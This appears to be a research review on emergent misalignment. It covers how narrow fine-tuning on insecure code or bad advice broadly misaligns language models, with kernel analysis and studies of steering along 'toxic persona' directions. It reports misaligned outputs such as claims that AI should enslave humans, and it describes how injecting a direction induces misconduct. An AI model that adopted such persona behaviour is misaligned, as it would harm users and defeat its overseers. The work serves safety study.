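# Why narrow training changes a model broadly: shared representations or the update rule

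## What spreads from narrow training, and what are the two proposed causes?

Emergent misalignment is a side effect of fine-tuning language models, which are neural networks that write text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one job. Narrow training on harmful examples, such as code with security holes or bad medical advice, sometimes makes the model misbehave on unrelated questions too, although developers expect fine-tuning to change little beyond the job it targets. Researchers disagree about whether the cause lies in the model as it was before fine-tuning or in the procedure that changes it.

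### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026, as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. Each example is an ordinary coding request followed by code with a vulnerability, such as an opening for SQL injection, which lets an attacker slip commands into a database (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*). The examples contain no comments disclosing the flaw and no statement of bad intent.

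The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to the publisher's press notice, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none. For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans.

That 20% comes from eight questions that the researchers selected. On 48 questions they had registered in advance, the rate was 6% (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). The 6% is probably the better guide to how often such a model misbehaves on questions that weren't picked for their effect.

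Betley and colleagues also ran a control that kept the vulnerable code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code as teaching material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The code is nearly the same in both sets, so exposure to bad code cannot be the whole explanation. The implied intent differs, because in the original set the assistant gives vulnerable code to a user who did not ask for it, while in the control it does as the user requested.

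Later work found limits to this control. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested the teaching set with GPT-4.1 and found significant misalignment when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. The framing may therefore have confined the effect to certain contexts without preventing it. Nadaf could not reproduce the ordering on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller open model: misaligned answers ranged from 1.8 to 5.2% after insecure code and from 4.5 to 8.0% after the teaching version. The control holds for GPT-4o on the standard questions, but it does not generalize to all models.

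Narrow training on subjects other than code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other domains, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and each set made the model broadly misaligned. Correct answers to the same kinds of question did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, which counts against the idea that fine-tuning merely wears safety training away.

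"Spillover" means a change in behaviour on inputs unlike the training examples, and emergent misalignment is the harmful kind. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) adds two conditions for emergent misalignment. The misaligned content must itself fall outside the training domain, so if a model trained on bad medical advice gives more of it, that does not count. The change must also be in behaviour, not a loss of competence.

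### Where the percentages come from

A second language model, the judge, usually scores the answers. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reproduces a typical pair of instructions. The first gives the judge the question and the answer and tells it to rate alignment from 0 (harmful, dangerous or unethical) to 100 (helpful, safe and ethical). The second tells it to rate coherence from 0 (nonsense) to 100 (clear and relevant). An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. The coherence condition matters because fine-tuning can damage a model, and a garbled answer may score badly on alignment without expressing anything harmful.

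The measured rate of misaligned answers can vary a lot with these rules. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the insecure-code recipe on an open coding model, the rate was 6.6% of coherent answers but 4.8% with all answers in the denominator. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored one fixed collection of answers and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge model and on whether an answer exactly at a cut-off counted. The judge also doesn't always match a human reader. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, scored 200 answers by hand for how evil they were, and their scores correlated with the judge's at about 0.6.

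The choice of questions matters just as much. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chat, and fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the eight original questions were misaligned. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rate on the same questions was 25%. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on insecure code and found a rate of zero on the original eight questions, but the rate of discriminatory answers on a different test had risen by 18% of the gap between its starting value and the maximum possible.

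A rate of 20% misaligned answers in one study and 3% in another therefore doesn't show that the first kind of training spreads further. Wang and colleagues, for example, used 44 questions and a stricter grader than the original study. Trustworthy comparisons keep the questions and grader the same and vary one thing about the training. Even then, the baseline should be the rate for a model fine-tuned on something harmless, not zero. When Gupta and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B only on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.88% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. Within a single study, the rate is crude but usable. Across 104 fine-tuned models, Domingues and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.84 between the rate on the eight questions and their own broader measure.

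### What fine-tuning does to a network

A network's *weights* are the numbers that set the strength of its connections, and a large model has billions of them. Each token enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by matrices of weights and passes on the result. These intermediate lists are the network's internal activity, and the pattern of activity an input produces is the network's *representation* of that input.

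In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, each list has 5,120 numbers, so one can picture it as a point in a 5,120-dimensional space. A *direction* is a line in that space, and moving along it strengthens or weakens some property of the output. Researchers test a candidate direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activity while the model runs, and then see how the answers change. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a "misaligned persona" direction that produces misaligned answers when added and reduces them when subtracted.

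Training needs a measure of error, the *loss*. For a language model it is

L(θ) = − Σ log p(next token | earlier tokens; θ),

where θ stands for all the weights and the sum runs over the tokens of the example answers. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the answers in the training set. If those answers contain vulnerable code, a low loss means that the model has become good at predicting vulnerable code.

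The *gradient*, ∇L, holds one number for each weight: how much the loss would change if that weight moved a little and the rest stayed put. *Backpropagation* computes all these numbers in a single backward pass. It first runs the example forward through the network, then carries the error at the output back through the layers. For a single connection the result is a product: the activity arriving at the connection, times the error signal that has come back to its far end. *Gradient descent* then takes the step

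θ ← θ − η∇L,

with a small step size η, and repeats this over many examples. (Practical versions such as Adam rescale each weight's step, but the gradient still supplies the raw material.) The loss covers the training examples and nothing else. If a weight helps both to write Python and to answer a question about dictators, the step moves it for the sake of the Python, and no term in the formula protects the answer about dictators.

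*Full fine-tuning* applies this step to every weight. *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, trains far fewer weights. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and learns an addition BA, where B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one, so the network uses W + BA. If W has 5,120 rows and columns and the rank is 32, B and A together hold about 328,000 numbers, compared with 26 million in W. Emergent misalignment can occur under both methods.

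### The two hypotheses

According to the *representation hypothesis*, the model already represents many kinds of bad behaviour together before the narrow training begins. Its original training text was full of swindlers and villains, and a general feature for that kind of speaker helps the model predict what they will do next, whether the subject is code, money or medicine. Training on insecure code strengthens this shared feature, which changes every answer that depends on it. The starting model therefore determines how the effects of narrow training spread, and they should spread in much the same way in any learner that uses the same representations.

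Wang and colleagues have an indirect argument for the shared-representation explanation. They also trained a model by reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. A score carries far less information than a page of text showing bad behavior, yet the model still became broadly misaligned. They infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. The inference is reasonable, but this kind of reinforcement learning still changes the weights by gradients, so the result doesn't show what a different update rule would have done.

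The *update-rule hypothesis* is that gradient descent causes the spread. Each step adjusts all the trainable weights together, each according to its effect on the training loss. Many of these weights also contribute to unrelated answers, so changes made for the narrow task alter those answers as a by-product. If so, the spread doesn't require the model to have already grouped bad behaviours together, and a learner that distributed its changes differently could learn the same narrow task without changing its other answers.

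Each hypothesis has an obvious gap on its own. If spillover were only a by-product of many weights changing at once, we would expect damage of all sorts, and it is unclear why so much of it looks malicious. The representation hypothesis doesn't explain by itself why training strengthens the general feature when the model could have learned the narrower rule of writing vulnerable code in reply to coding requests. Something must make the general change easier to learn, and it may well involve the update rule.

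Domingues and colleagues sort the published explanations into three groups, based on a latent persona, the intent implied by the data, and the training process. The first two belong with the representation hypothesis. Implied intent can affect an unrelated answer only if the model encodes intent in a form it also uses to produce that answer. Nadaf similarly distinguishes "inference" from "accumulation" and notes that they lead to different predictions. If the model treats bad examples as evidence about their author, a fixed amount of bad data should do more harm when spread over several domains than when kept in one. If the broad change is only a by-product of optimisation, spreading the data should weaken it.

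The two causes can also work together. In backpropagation, each weight's gradient is a product that includes the activity arriving at the connection, so every update depends on the model's representations. Those representations might make some broad changes easy, while the update rule determines whether training produces them. The practical question is how much the spillover changes when one factor varies and the other stays fixed.

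| Experiment | If the representation is the cause | If the update rule is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Keep gradient descent, change the representation (for example, remove a shared direction during training) | Spillover shrinks or vanishes | Spillover continues through other weights |
| Keep the model and the data, change the learner | Spillover stays about the same, provided the new learner works through the same representations | Spillover changes with the rule, and may vanish |

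The teaching-material control fits neither row because it varies both factors at once. Changing the request changes the internal activity that the example produces, which in turn changes the gradient.

Each row also needs a safeguard. In the first, removing a direction might simply damage the model, so the experimenter should remove a random direction of comparable size from a second copy and check that both copies still learn the narrow task. In the second, a learner that has barely picked up the insecure code will show little spillover because it has learned so little, so the experimenter should compare learners that have mastered the training examples equally well. The update rule itself must also differ. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning schedule and found no strong run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training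 loss, but all its schedules still followed the gradient. A sharper test would use a local rule, under which a connection changes using only the signals available at that connection.

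## How does a change learned on one input reach another input?

A fine-tuning step on insecure code changes weights that the model also uses to answer a question about dictators. If the step is small, a short calculation gives the resulting change in that answer. The model's representations and the update rule are separate factors in this calculation, so researchers can in principle measure the two proposed causes separately.

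### The first-order formula

Take a network with a single output number f(x) for each input x. The number could be, say, how strongly the answer to x leans towards harmful advice. When a training step changes the weights by a small amount Δθ, the output changes by about

Δf(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · Δθ.

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output on x, not of the loss. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The approximation is first-order, meaning it treats the output as a straight-line function of the weights over the step.

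Gradient descent determines Δθ. The loss depends on the weights only through the outputs on the training inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, so each training input contributes its own gradient ∇f(xᵢ), scaled by an error eᵢ. For the squared loss ½(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))², where yᵢ is the target, the error is the shortfall yᵢ − f(xᵢ). With η as the step size, or learning rate, the step is

Δθ = η Σᵢ eᵢ ∇f(xᵢ).

Putting this into the first equation gives

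Δf(x) ≈ η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) eᵢ, where K(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ).

The output on x changes by the learning rate times the sum, over the training inputs, of the kernel times the error. The *kernel* K assigns each pair of inputs a number that determines how much learning on one changes the output on the other. This kernel is called the neural tangent kernel, and Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* to describe how very wide networks learn.

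The input x doesn't have to be in the training set. The kernel between the question about dictators and each coding example is rarely exactly zero. If it is positive, the answer moves the same way as the training output, and if it is negative, the answer moves the opposite way.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) illustrates this with a small network that reads handwritten digits. A training step that teaches it to label one image as a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for similar-looking images of another digit, such as a 9. That probability barely changes for images that look quite different. Over many steps the influence between fours and nines builds up, and the network ends up giving "9" a noticeably higher probability when the image is a 4.

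The same authors derive a version for language models. A language model has one output score for every token in its vocabulary, so the kernel for a pair of positions in two texts is a square table with a row and a column for each token. The error is the gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the token that comes next in the training answer. An extra factor converts changes in the scores into changes in log-probabilities, and the sum runs over all the tokens of the training answer. The formula is otherwise the same, and the part it leaves out shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

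### The kernel as a sum of products

The kernel is built from the same two quantities as backpropagation, activities and returning signals. For one layer, let a(x) be the list of activities entering the layer on input x, and let g(x) be the list of returning signals, one for each unit the layer feeds into. Each returning signal measures how much the output would change if that unit's input changed slightly. The layer's gradient is the table of all products of an entry of g(x) with an entry of a(x).

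To compute the kernel, we take the dot product of two such tables, one for each input. Each entry is a product, so this dot product factorises into [a(x) · a(xᵢ)] × [g(x) · g(xᵢ)]. Summing this over all layers gives the whole kernel.

Now suppose that a different update rule trains the network. It still multiplies the arriving activity by some signal, but the signal is r(xᵢ) instead of the true gradient signal g(xᵢ). The weights therefore move differently. The output on x still responds to a given weight change exactly as before, because that response depends on the network and not on the procedure that trains it. So g(x) stays, g(xᵢ) becomes r(xᵢ), and the kernel is

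K(x, xᵢ) = Σ over layers [a(x) · a(xᵢ)] × [g(x) · r(xᵢ)].

Apart from some scaling constants, this is the effective kernel that Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) derive for gradient descent and several alternatives in *The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks*. The term [a(x) · a(xᵢ)] is the *representation similarity* of the two inputs at that layer. The term [g(x) · r(xᵢ)] is the *signal agreement*, which measures how well the signal the rule used on the training input matches the true gradient signal on the other input. A layer contributes to spillover only if both terms are non-zero. If two inputs produce nearly identical activity in a layer but the rule sends back a signal unrelated to the gradient, learning in that layer changes the output for the other input very little.

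In all the networks that Bordelon and Pehlevan study, the output layer learns by its true gradient, and its signal agreement is always 1. Its contribution to the kernel therefore equals the representation similarity of the two inputs, whichever rule trains the layers below. For some local rules, this is the only contribution at the start of training.

The two hypotheses explain the spread of a change through different measurable quantities. In the representation hypothesis, the quantity is the similarity between the model's representations of two inputs, such as insecure code and a request for financial advice. An experimenter can measure it by running the model on both and comparing the activity. In the update-rule hypothesis, the quantity is the agreement between the true gradient signal and the rule's signal, which can be measured by computing both and comparing them. Replacing the rule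 at the start of training changes the signal agreement but none of the representation similarities.

The formula doesn't separate the two explanations as cleanly as it appears to, because the true gradient signal g(x) depends on the weights in all the later layers, which are also part of the starting model. Under plain gradient descent, signal agreement is high when two inputs use the later layers in the same way, which is arguably another form of shared representation. Large signal agreement under gradient descent therefore doesn't favour the update-rule hypothesis. Useful evidence would come from changing the update rule and measuring how much signal agreement and spillover fall together.

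### A worked example with two topics

An output layer alone can show spillover. Let each input have three features: one that medical and financial requests share, one for medicine and one for finance. A medical request is (3, 1, 0) and a financial request is (3, 0, 1). The output is the weighted sum f(x) = w · x, and all three weights start at zero, so both outputs are zero. Narrow training then uses a target output of 1, meaning bad advice, for the medical request and leaves the financial request out of the training set.

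The *delta rule* changes each weight by the learning rate times the error times the weight's input feature. The rule is local, since each update uses only that weight's input and an error broadcast to all the weights. It is also exact gradient descent on the squared loss, because in a single layer the derivative of the output with respect to a weight is the feature that weight multiplies.

The error on the medical request is 1. The kernel of the medical request with itself is 3² + 1² = 10, so a learning rate of 0.1 corrects the error in one step. The weights become 0.1 × 1 × (3, 1, 0) = (0.3, 0.1, 0), and the medical output becomes 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The financial output is now 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. The network has learned to give bad medical advice and, without training on any financial example, has moved nine-tenths of the way to giving bad financial advice. The kernel between the two requests is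 3 × 3 = 9, so 9/10 of the correction carries over to the financial request.

If the shared feature is weakened from 3 to 1, the medical request becomes (1, 1, 0) and the financial request becomes (1, 0, 1). The medical request's kernel with itself falls to 2, so a learning rate of 0.5 corrects the error. The weights become (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the financial output rises to 0.5. If the requests shared no feature, the financial output would not change.

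A local rule produces spillover whenever two inputs share an active feature, so spillover doesn't require backpropagation, many layers, or a rule that coordinates all the weights. This is evidence against the simplest version of the update-rule hypothesis, that a local rule would stop the spread just by being local. The question remains open for deep networks, because local rules and gradient descent make the same updates only in the output layer.

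### Low-cost directions

The weights (0, 1, 0) would also solve the medical task, giving an output of 1 on the medical request while leaving the financial output at zero. Gradient descent reaches the broad solution, (0.3, 0.1, 0), instead of this narrow one because the broad solution is much closer to the starting weights, at a straight-line distance of 0.32 rather than 1. Moving the shared weight by one unit changes the medical output by 3, while moving the medical weight by one unit changes it by only 1, so most of the correction goes into the shared weight.

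An *efficient direction* is a change of weights that lowers the training loss a lot for its size. In the example, the most efficient direction is (3, 1, 0), which also changes the financial output. Efficient directions may explain why the general change is easier to learn than the narrow one, a gap in the representation hypothesis noted in the previous section. If many kinds of bad behaviour share a strong feature, adjusting how the model uses that feature lowers the loss on insecure code faster than building a rule that applies only to code.

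The stronger the shared feature, the larger the weights the narrow solution needs relative to the broad one. Suppose the training set also contained the financial request, with a target of 0. Repeated delta-rule steps would then settle at about (0.16, 0.53, −0.47), which gives 1 on the medical request and 0 on the financial one. These weights have length 0.73, more than twice the 0.32 of the broad solution. With a shared feature of 1, the narrow solution has length 0.82, only slightly more than the broad solution's 0.71. The delta rule can find either solution, and it finds the broad one when nothing in the training data penalises it.

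The size of a weight change also depends on the update rule. Some rules multiply the gradient by a matrix M, called the rule's *metric*, before taking the step. (Many mathematicians use the word for the inverse of M.) The size of a change Δθ is the square root of Δθᵀ M⁻¹ Δθ, which is ordinary length when M leaves the gradient unchanged. The more M scales up a weight's gradient, the less a given change to that weight adds to the size.

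Suppose the requests keep their original shared feature of 3, but the update rule multiplies the shared weight's step by one ninth. Correcting the medical error then gives weights of about (0.17, 0.5, 0), and the financial output moves by 0.5. Weakening the shared feature to 1 produced the same spillover, but here the representation is unchanged. If the rule froze the shared weight, the network would learn (0, 1, 0) and the financial output would stay at zero.

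Most fine-tuning uses a metric of this general kind. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) argue that Adam, the usual optimiser, behaves early in training approximately like a rule that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. Every weight with a non-zero gradient then moves by the same amount. The paper derives a different kernel for this rule, ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(xᵢ)). In the two-topic example, the rule would correct the medical error with weights (0.25, 0.25, 0) and move the financial output by 0.75.

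| Shared feature | Update rule | Weights after the correction | Change in financial output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Delta rule | (0.3, 0.1, 0) | 0.9 |
| 1 | Delta rule | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| 3 | Sign of the gradient only | (0.25, 0.25, 0) | 0.75 |
| 3 | Delta rule, shared weight's step cut to one ninth | (0.17, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |

All four learners do equally well on the medical request, so the differences between them don't come from how much each one learned. To tell a weaker shared feature from an update rule that discourages changes to the shared weight, a study would have to measure the features as well as the results in the final column.

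LoRA changes which weights are trained but probably leaves the kernel much the same. In the usual set-up, B starts at zero and A starts as a random matrix, so only B receives a gradient at first, and B's input is A times the layer's input. A random matrix roughly preserves dot products if its rank isn't too small, so two inputs with similar representations at the full layer still have similar representations after A is applied. Malladi and colleagues use the kernel to explain why low-rank methods like LoRA perform about as well as full fine-tuning. The same reasoning would explain why emergent misalignment occurs under both.

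### Measurements in language models

Researchers have begun to measure parts of the kernel in real models. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, splits it into the output layer's contribution, which depends only on how similar the final representations are, and the contribution of everything below. Between unrelated samples, the average cosine similarity of the final representations was 0.606 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.656 in Qwen2.5-3B, two small open models. (Cosine similarity is the dot product after scaling both lists to length 1. In the worked example it is 0.9 with the strong shared feature and 0.5 with the weak one.)

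Those values suggest that training on one text could affect a model's output on almost any other considerably, but mostly in an uninteresting way. Tomihari proves that if all these similarities are non-negative, the output layer's contribution gives its largest boost to the token the model was trained on, whatever the context. Training on insecure code would then make tokens from that code more likely everywhere, which doesn't easily explain a model that says AI should enslave humans. So the output layer's contribution probably can't explain emergent misalignment by itself, and the layers below, where signal agreement depends on the update rule, must matter too. Average similarity is also a poor guide to which changes reach which prompts. Li and colleagues found that prompts whose representations were closer to the training data before fine-tuning tended to get more harmful answers afterwards.

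In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring the kernel for emergent misalignment. They took the 6,000 insecure coding examples from the original experiment and 6,000 matched secure ones, and compared the gradient of each with the gradients of harmful answers to non-coding questions. To reduce the computation, they used only the last four blocks of layers and compressed each layer's gradient into two short lists of numbers, one from the activity and one from the returning signals. In each layer, they multiplied the similarity of the activity lists by the similarity of the signal lists, then summed across layers to get a score with the same form as the kernel under gradient descent. They then measured how often a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

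The insecure example scored higher 55.2% of the time in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B before fine-tuning on insecure code and 60.4% of the time after. In Mistral-Small-24B, the figure rose from 43.1% to 86.5%. If the link between insecure code and broad harm were fully present in the starting model, we would expect to see it before fine-tuning, but it was faint in Qwen and absent in Mistral.

But this is weak evidence against the representation hypothesis. The score uses gradients of the loss, which combine the kernel with the errors, and the errors change as the model learns to produce harmful answers. The score also leaves out most of the network. Because it is relative, it could be near 50% even if insecure and secure code both had large kernels with harmful answers. It can also be erratic. When Reddy and colleagues scored the training examples with the fine-tuned Qwen model but took the harmful answers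 from Mistral, the insecure example scored higher only 24.7% of the time. The results are stronger evidence that gradient similarities in the starting model can differ a lot from those in the fine-tuned one.

### Small steps and changing representations

In the two-topic example, the formula is exact for a step of any size because the output is a linear function of the weights. A deep network's output is nonlinear in its weights, so the formula holds only for a small step. To cover a full training run, which consists of many steps, one can apply the formula at each step with the current kernel and add up the changes. The starting model's kernel predicts the total change only if the kernel stays roughly constant during training.

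Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. In real networks it varies. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) explains that it can shift as the network comes to treat different inputs as similar. Ren and Sutherland make the weaker assumption that the relative influence of one input on the others stays fairly stable, and they report checks of this on digits and language models.

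The evidence that fine-tuning behaves like learning with a fixed kernel is mixed. Malladi and colleagues found across 14 language tasks that kernel behaviour often described the training when a meaningful prompt turned the task into filling in a missing word. But they focused mainly on learning from a few dozen examples, and an emergent-misalignment run uses thousands. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2025) shows that fine-tuning becomes equivalent to learning with a fixed kernel if the loss includes a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, but ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

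Narrow training changes a model's representations of inputs outside the training set too. Zhang and colleagues compared internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning and found moderate to high overlap between the shifts on the training prompts and the shifts on the evaluation prompts. These shifts may make the representations of the two kinds of input more or less similar in later training steps.

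Longer training makes the effects of shared representations and the update rule harder to separate. Bordelon and Pehlevan distinguish *lazy* training, in which the activity in each layer hardly changes and the kernel stays fixed, from *rich* training, in which both evolve in a way that depends on the update rule. In rich training, two learners could start from the same model and gradually develop different representations because their rules differ. A difference in spillover at the end would then reflect both factors, even though the experimenter had varied only the rule. To separate them, an experimenter would have to measure representation similarity during training as well as before it, or compare the learners early, while their representations still match.

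## Does a misaligned direction exist before the narrow training?

According to the representation hypothesis, narrow training strengthens a representation the model already has. Several groups have looked for this representation as a direction in activation space and have found candidates in many models. Most of these searches started with a model that was already misaligned, so the narrow training could have created the directions. To show that a direction existed before the training, a researcher has to find it in a model that has had no narrow training and show that it affects behaviour there.

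### Three ways of finding a direction

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Wang and colleagues trained one on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, the version before OpenAI trained it to chat. Its dictionary has 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active on any one token. They ran the chat model on their 44 test questions before and after narrow training and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose. They then steered the original chat model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

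They call the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature. The pretraining documents that activate it most are quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responds to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, especially those that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. A jailbreak of that kind activates it more strongly than a harmless request 96% of the time, and more strongly than another kind of jailbreak 93% of the time. Adding the feature's direction produces misaligned answers, and subtracting it reduces them. When steered towards it, the original GPT-4o answered in the voice of a comically evil character.

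Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm. Steering with the toxic persona feature increases illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features produces factual errors. So the "misaligned persona" in GPT-4o is probably a family of related features.

Because the dictionary came from the base model, narrow training cannot have created these directions. But it did guide the choice among 2.1 million features, so it helps to know what an arbitrary one does. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran that control in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They repeated the search on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters and picked 126 features, mostly because their descriptions mentioned topics such as manipulation, jailbreaks or refusal. About a fifth of these made an aligned model give coherent misaligned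 answers. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, produced such answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after narrow training of the same model. In the other three models, random features from the same pool averaged 0.2% or less at their most effective strength, while the chosen features averaged between 2.2% and 4.6%. Subtracting a feature for megalomaniac declarations also reduced the rate in the misaligned Gemma 2 models to about 1%.

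A simpler method, which needs no dictionary, is to collect misaligned and aligned answers, average the model's internal activity over each group, and subtract one average from the other. Soligo and colleagues took this general approach in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Li and colleagues summarise the paper's main finding as being that different misaligned models converge on similar directions.

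Drake and Eberstadt used a difference of means to find a misaligned direction in Qwen2.5 models. They took a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on bad medical advice and removed its own misaligned direction from its activations while it wrote answers. The share of misaligned answers fell from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction left it near 22%. Removing the misaligned direction at every layer lowered the share to 3.1% but made the answers somewhat less coherent.

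Drake and Eberstadt also looked for the direction in the base model, because a difference of means taken from a misaligned model can't by itself show whether the direction existed before the narrow training. In the base model, the direction separated misaligned from aligned text with a score of about 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the labels shuffled, the score fell to chance.

*Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by using contrasting prompts, which don't require a misaligned model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. One prompt tells the model to be evil and another tells it to be harmless. A judge model discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended character, and the difference in mean activity between the remaining two groups is the *persona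 vector*. The 2026 paper adds such a vector to OLMo-3-7B, an open base model, and measures how evil its text is on a scale from 0 to 100. From a starting level of 1 to 2, the average rose by 21.5 points in dialogues, 11.2 in descriptions of a character and 6.7 in stories.

Evil and harmless answers contain different words, so a vector obtained from contrasting prompts may reflect the content of the text as well as the model's representation of the speaker.

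### Nadaf's test with identical text

To remove that difference, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write a response under a neutral instruction and then read it twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. The response was byte-for-byte identical both times, so any difference in activity over its tokens must come from the description of the speaker. The model had received no misalignment training, and Nadaf used no fine-tuned model to choose the directions.

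Nadaf did this in four domains (code, medicine, finance and sport). For each, he collected the activity differences from many pairs and kept the four directions that accounted for most of them. These directions span a *subspace*, a flat four-dimensional slice of the 5,120-dimensional space of activity. Two such subspaces have an overlap of 1 if they coincide and an average of 0.00078 (4/5,120) if they are random. The overlap between domains averaged 0.513, or 657 times chance, and ranged only from 0.479 to 0.545 across the six pairs.

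The figure of 657 is less impressive than it sounds, because two random subspaces in so large a space hardly overlap. An overlap of 0.513 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Nadaf repeated the extraction with descriptions of writing style, such as formal and casual. The style subspaces overlapped even more across domains, at 0.801, so high overlap across domains is not specific to good and bad character.

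The "reckless" subspace lies mostly outside the style subspace, which it would not if it were only a matter of tone. Nadaf combined the four domains into one shared core for each type of contrast. The persona core overlapped the style core at 0.182 and the topic core at 0.097, so about four-fifths of the persona core lies outside style. The direction probably does include some tone, since 0.182 is more than a hundred times the overlap that two random cores would give.

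Nadaf then added the extracted direction to the untouched model at three layers while it answered questions. As the dose increased, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. The last of these rates is higher than the 27.7% for a version of the model fine-tuned on bad data. At least 98% of the responses stayed coherent, and a random vector of the same size produced no misalignment at any dose. At doses above these, most of the output was incoherent.

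This is the best available evidence that the structure exists before the narrow training. The model had never seen the bad data, the text was fixed, and steering the model along the extracted direction was enough to produce broad misconduct.

Nadaf measured how narrow training had shifted the activity of three published fine-tunes of the same Qwen model away from the original. One was trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports advice. After he subtracted a component common to all three, the shifts still had a similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction. The same procedure gave 0.11 for random LoRA weights.

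The comparison with random weights is a weak test because all three real models had learned to write confident paragraphs of advice, which could explain some of their agreement. Models fine-tuned on good advice in the same three domains would have been a better control. The 0.90 also measures how well the trained models agree with each other, and a high value doesn't by itself show that their shared shift lies inside the subspace from the untouched model.

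Nadaf, the sole author, tested one model at one size and fine-tuned it only with LoRA. The model had already been through instruction training, so the experiment can't show whether the structure came from pretraining or later training. The extracted direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.565 with a direction for the model's usual assistant character. Part of the injection's effect may be to push the model out of that character.

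### The transplant

Drake and Eberstadt tested whether a misalignment direction from one model would also misalign another. They estimated the direction from fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models and added it to a different checkpoint that shared only its pretraining with the source. Across three separately trained sources, 2.83% of all answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same size. In a larger run with one source, the rate was 3.55%, compared with 0.90% for a random direction and 0.55% with no steering. An unrelated direction for positive and negative sentiment gave 0.38%.

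The gap between 2.83% and 1.1% is small in absolute terms, but the effect Drake and Eberstadt were trying to reproduce was also small. In the same study, LoRA training on insecure code made 3.4% of a 32-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned. The misaligned answers after the transplant were also spread over all eight questions. They could not estimate a direction from a fourth source model because it misbehaved too rarely.

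The recipient had not been through the source's fine-tuning, yet its later layers turned the added activity into misaligned answers. The two checkpoints must therefore have shared some way of responding to that direction since pretraining. The result is stronger evidence that the model already responded to the direction before fine-tuning than that it already used it, because the direction itself came from fine-tuned models.

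Drake and Eberstadt steered a base model, which had no instruction training, in the same way, and it mostly lost coherence. They conclude that the base model represents the direction but can't express it reliably as behaviour. This may be why the direction had to be applied to a different model from the one it came from.

### Where the direction comes from

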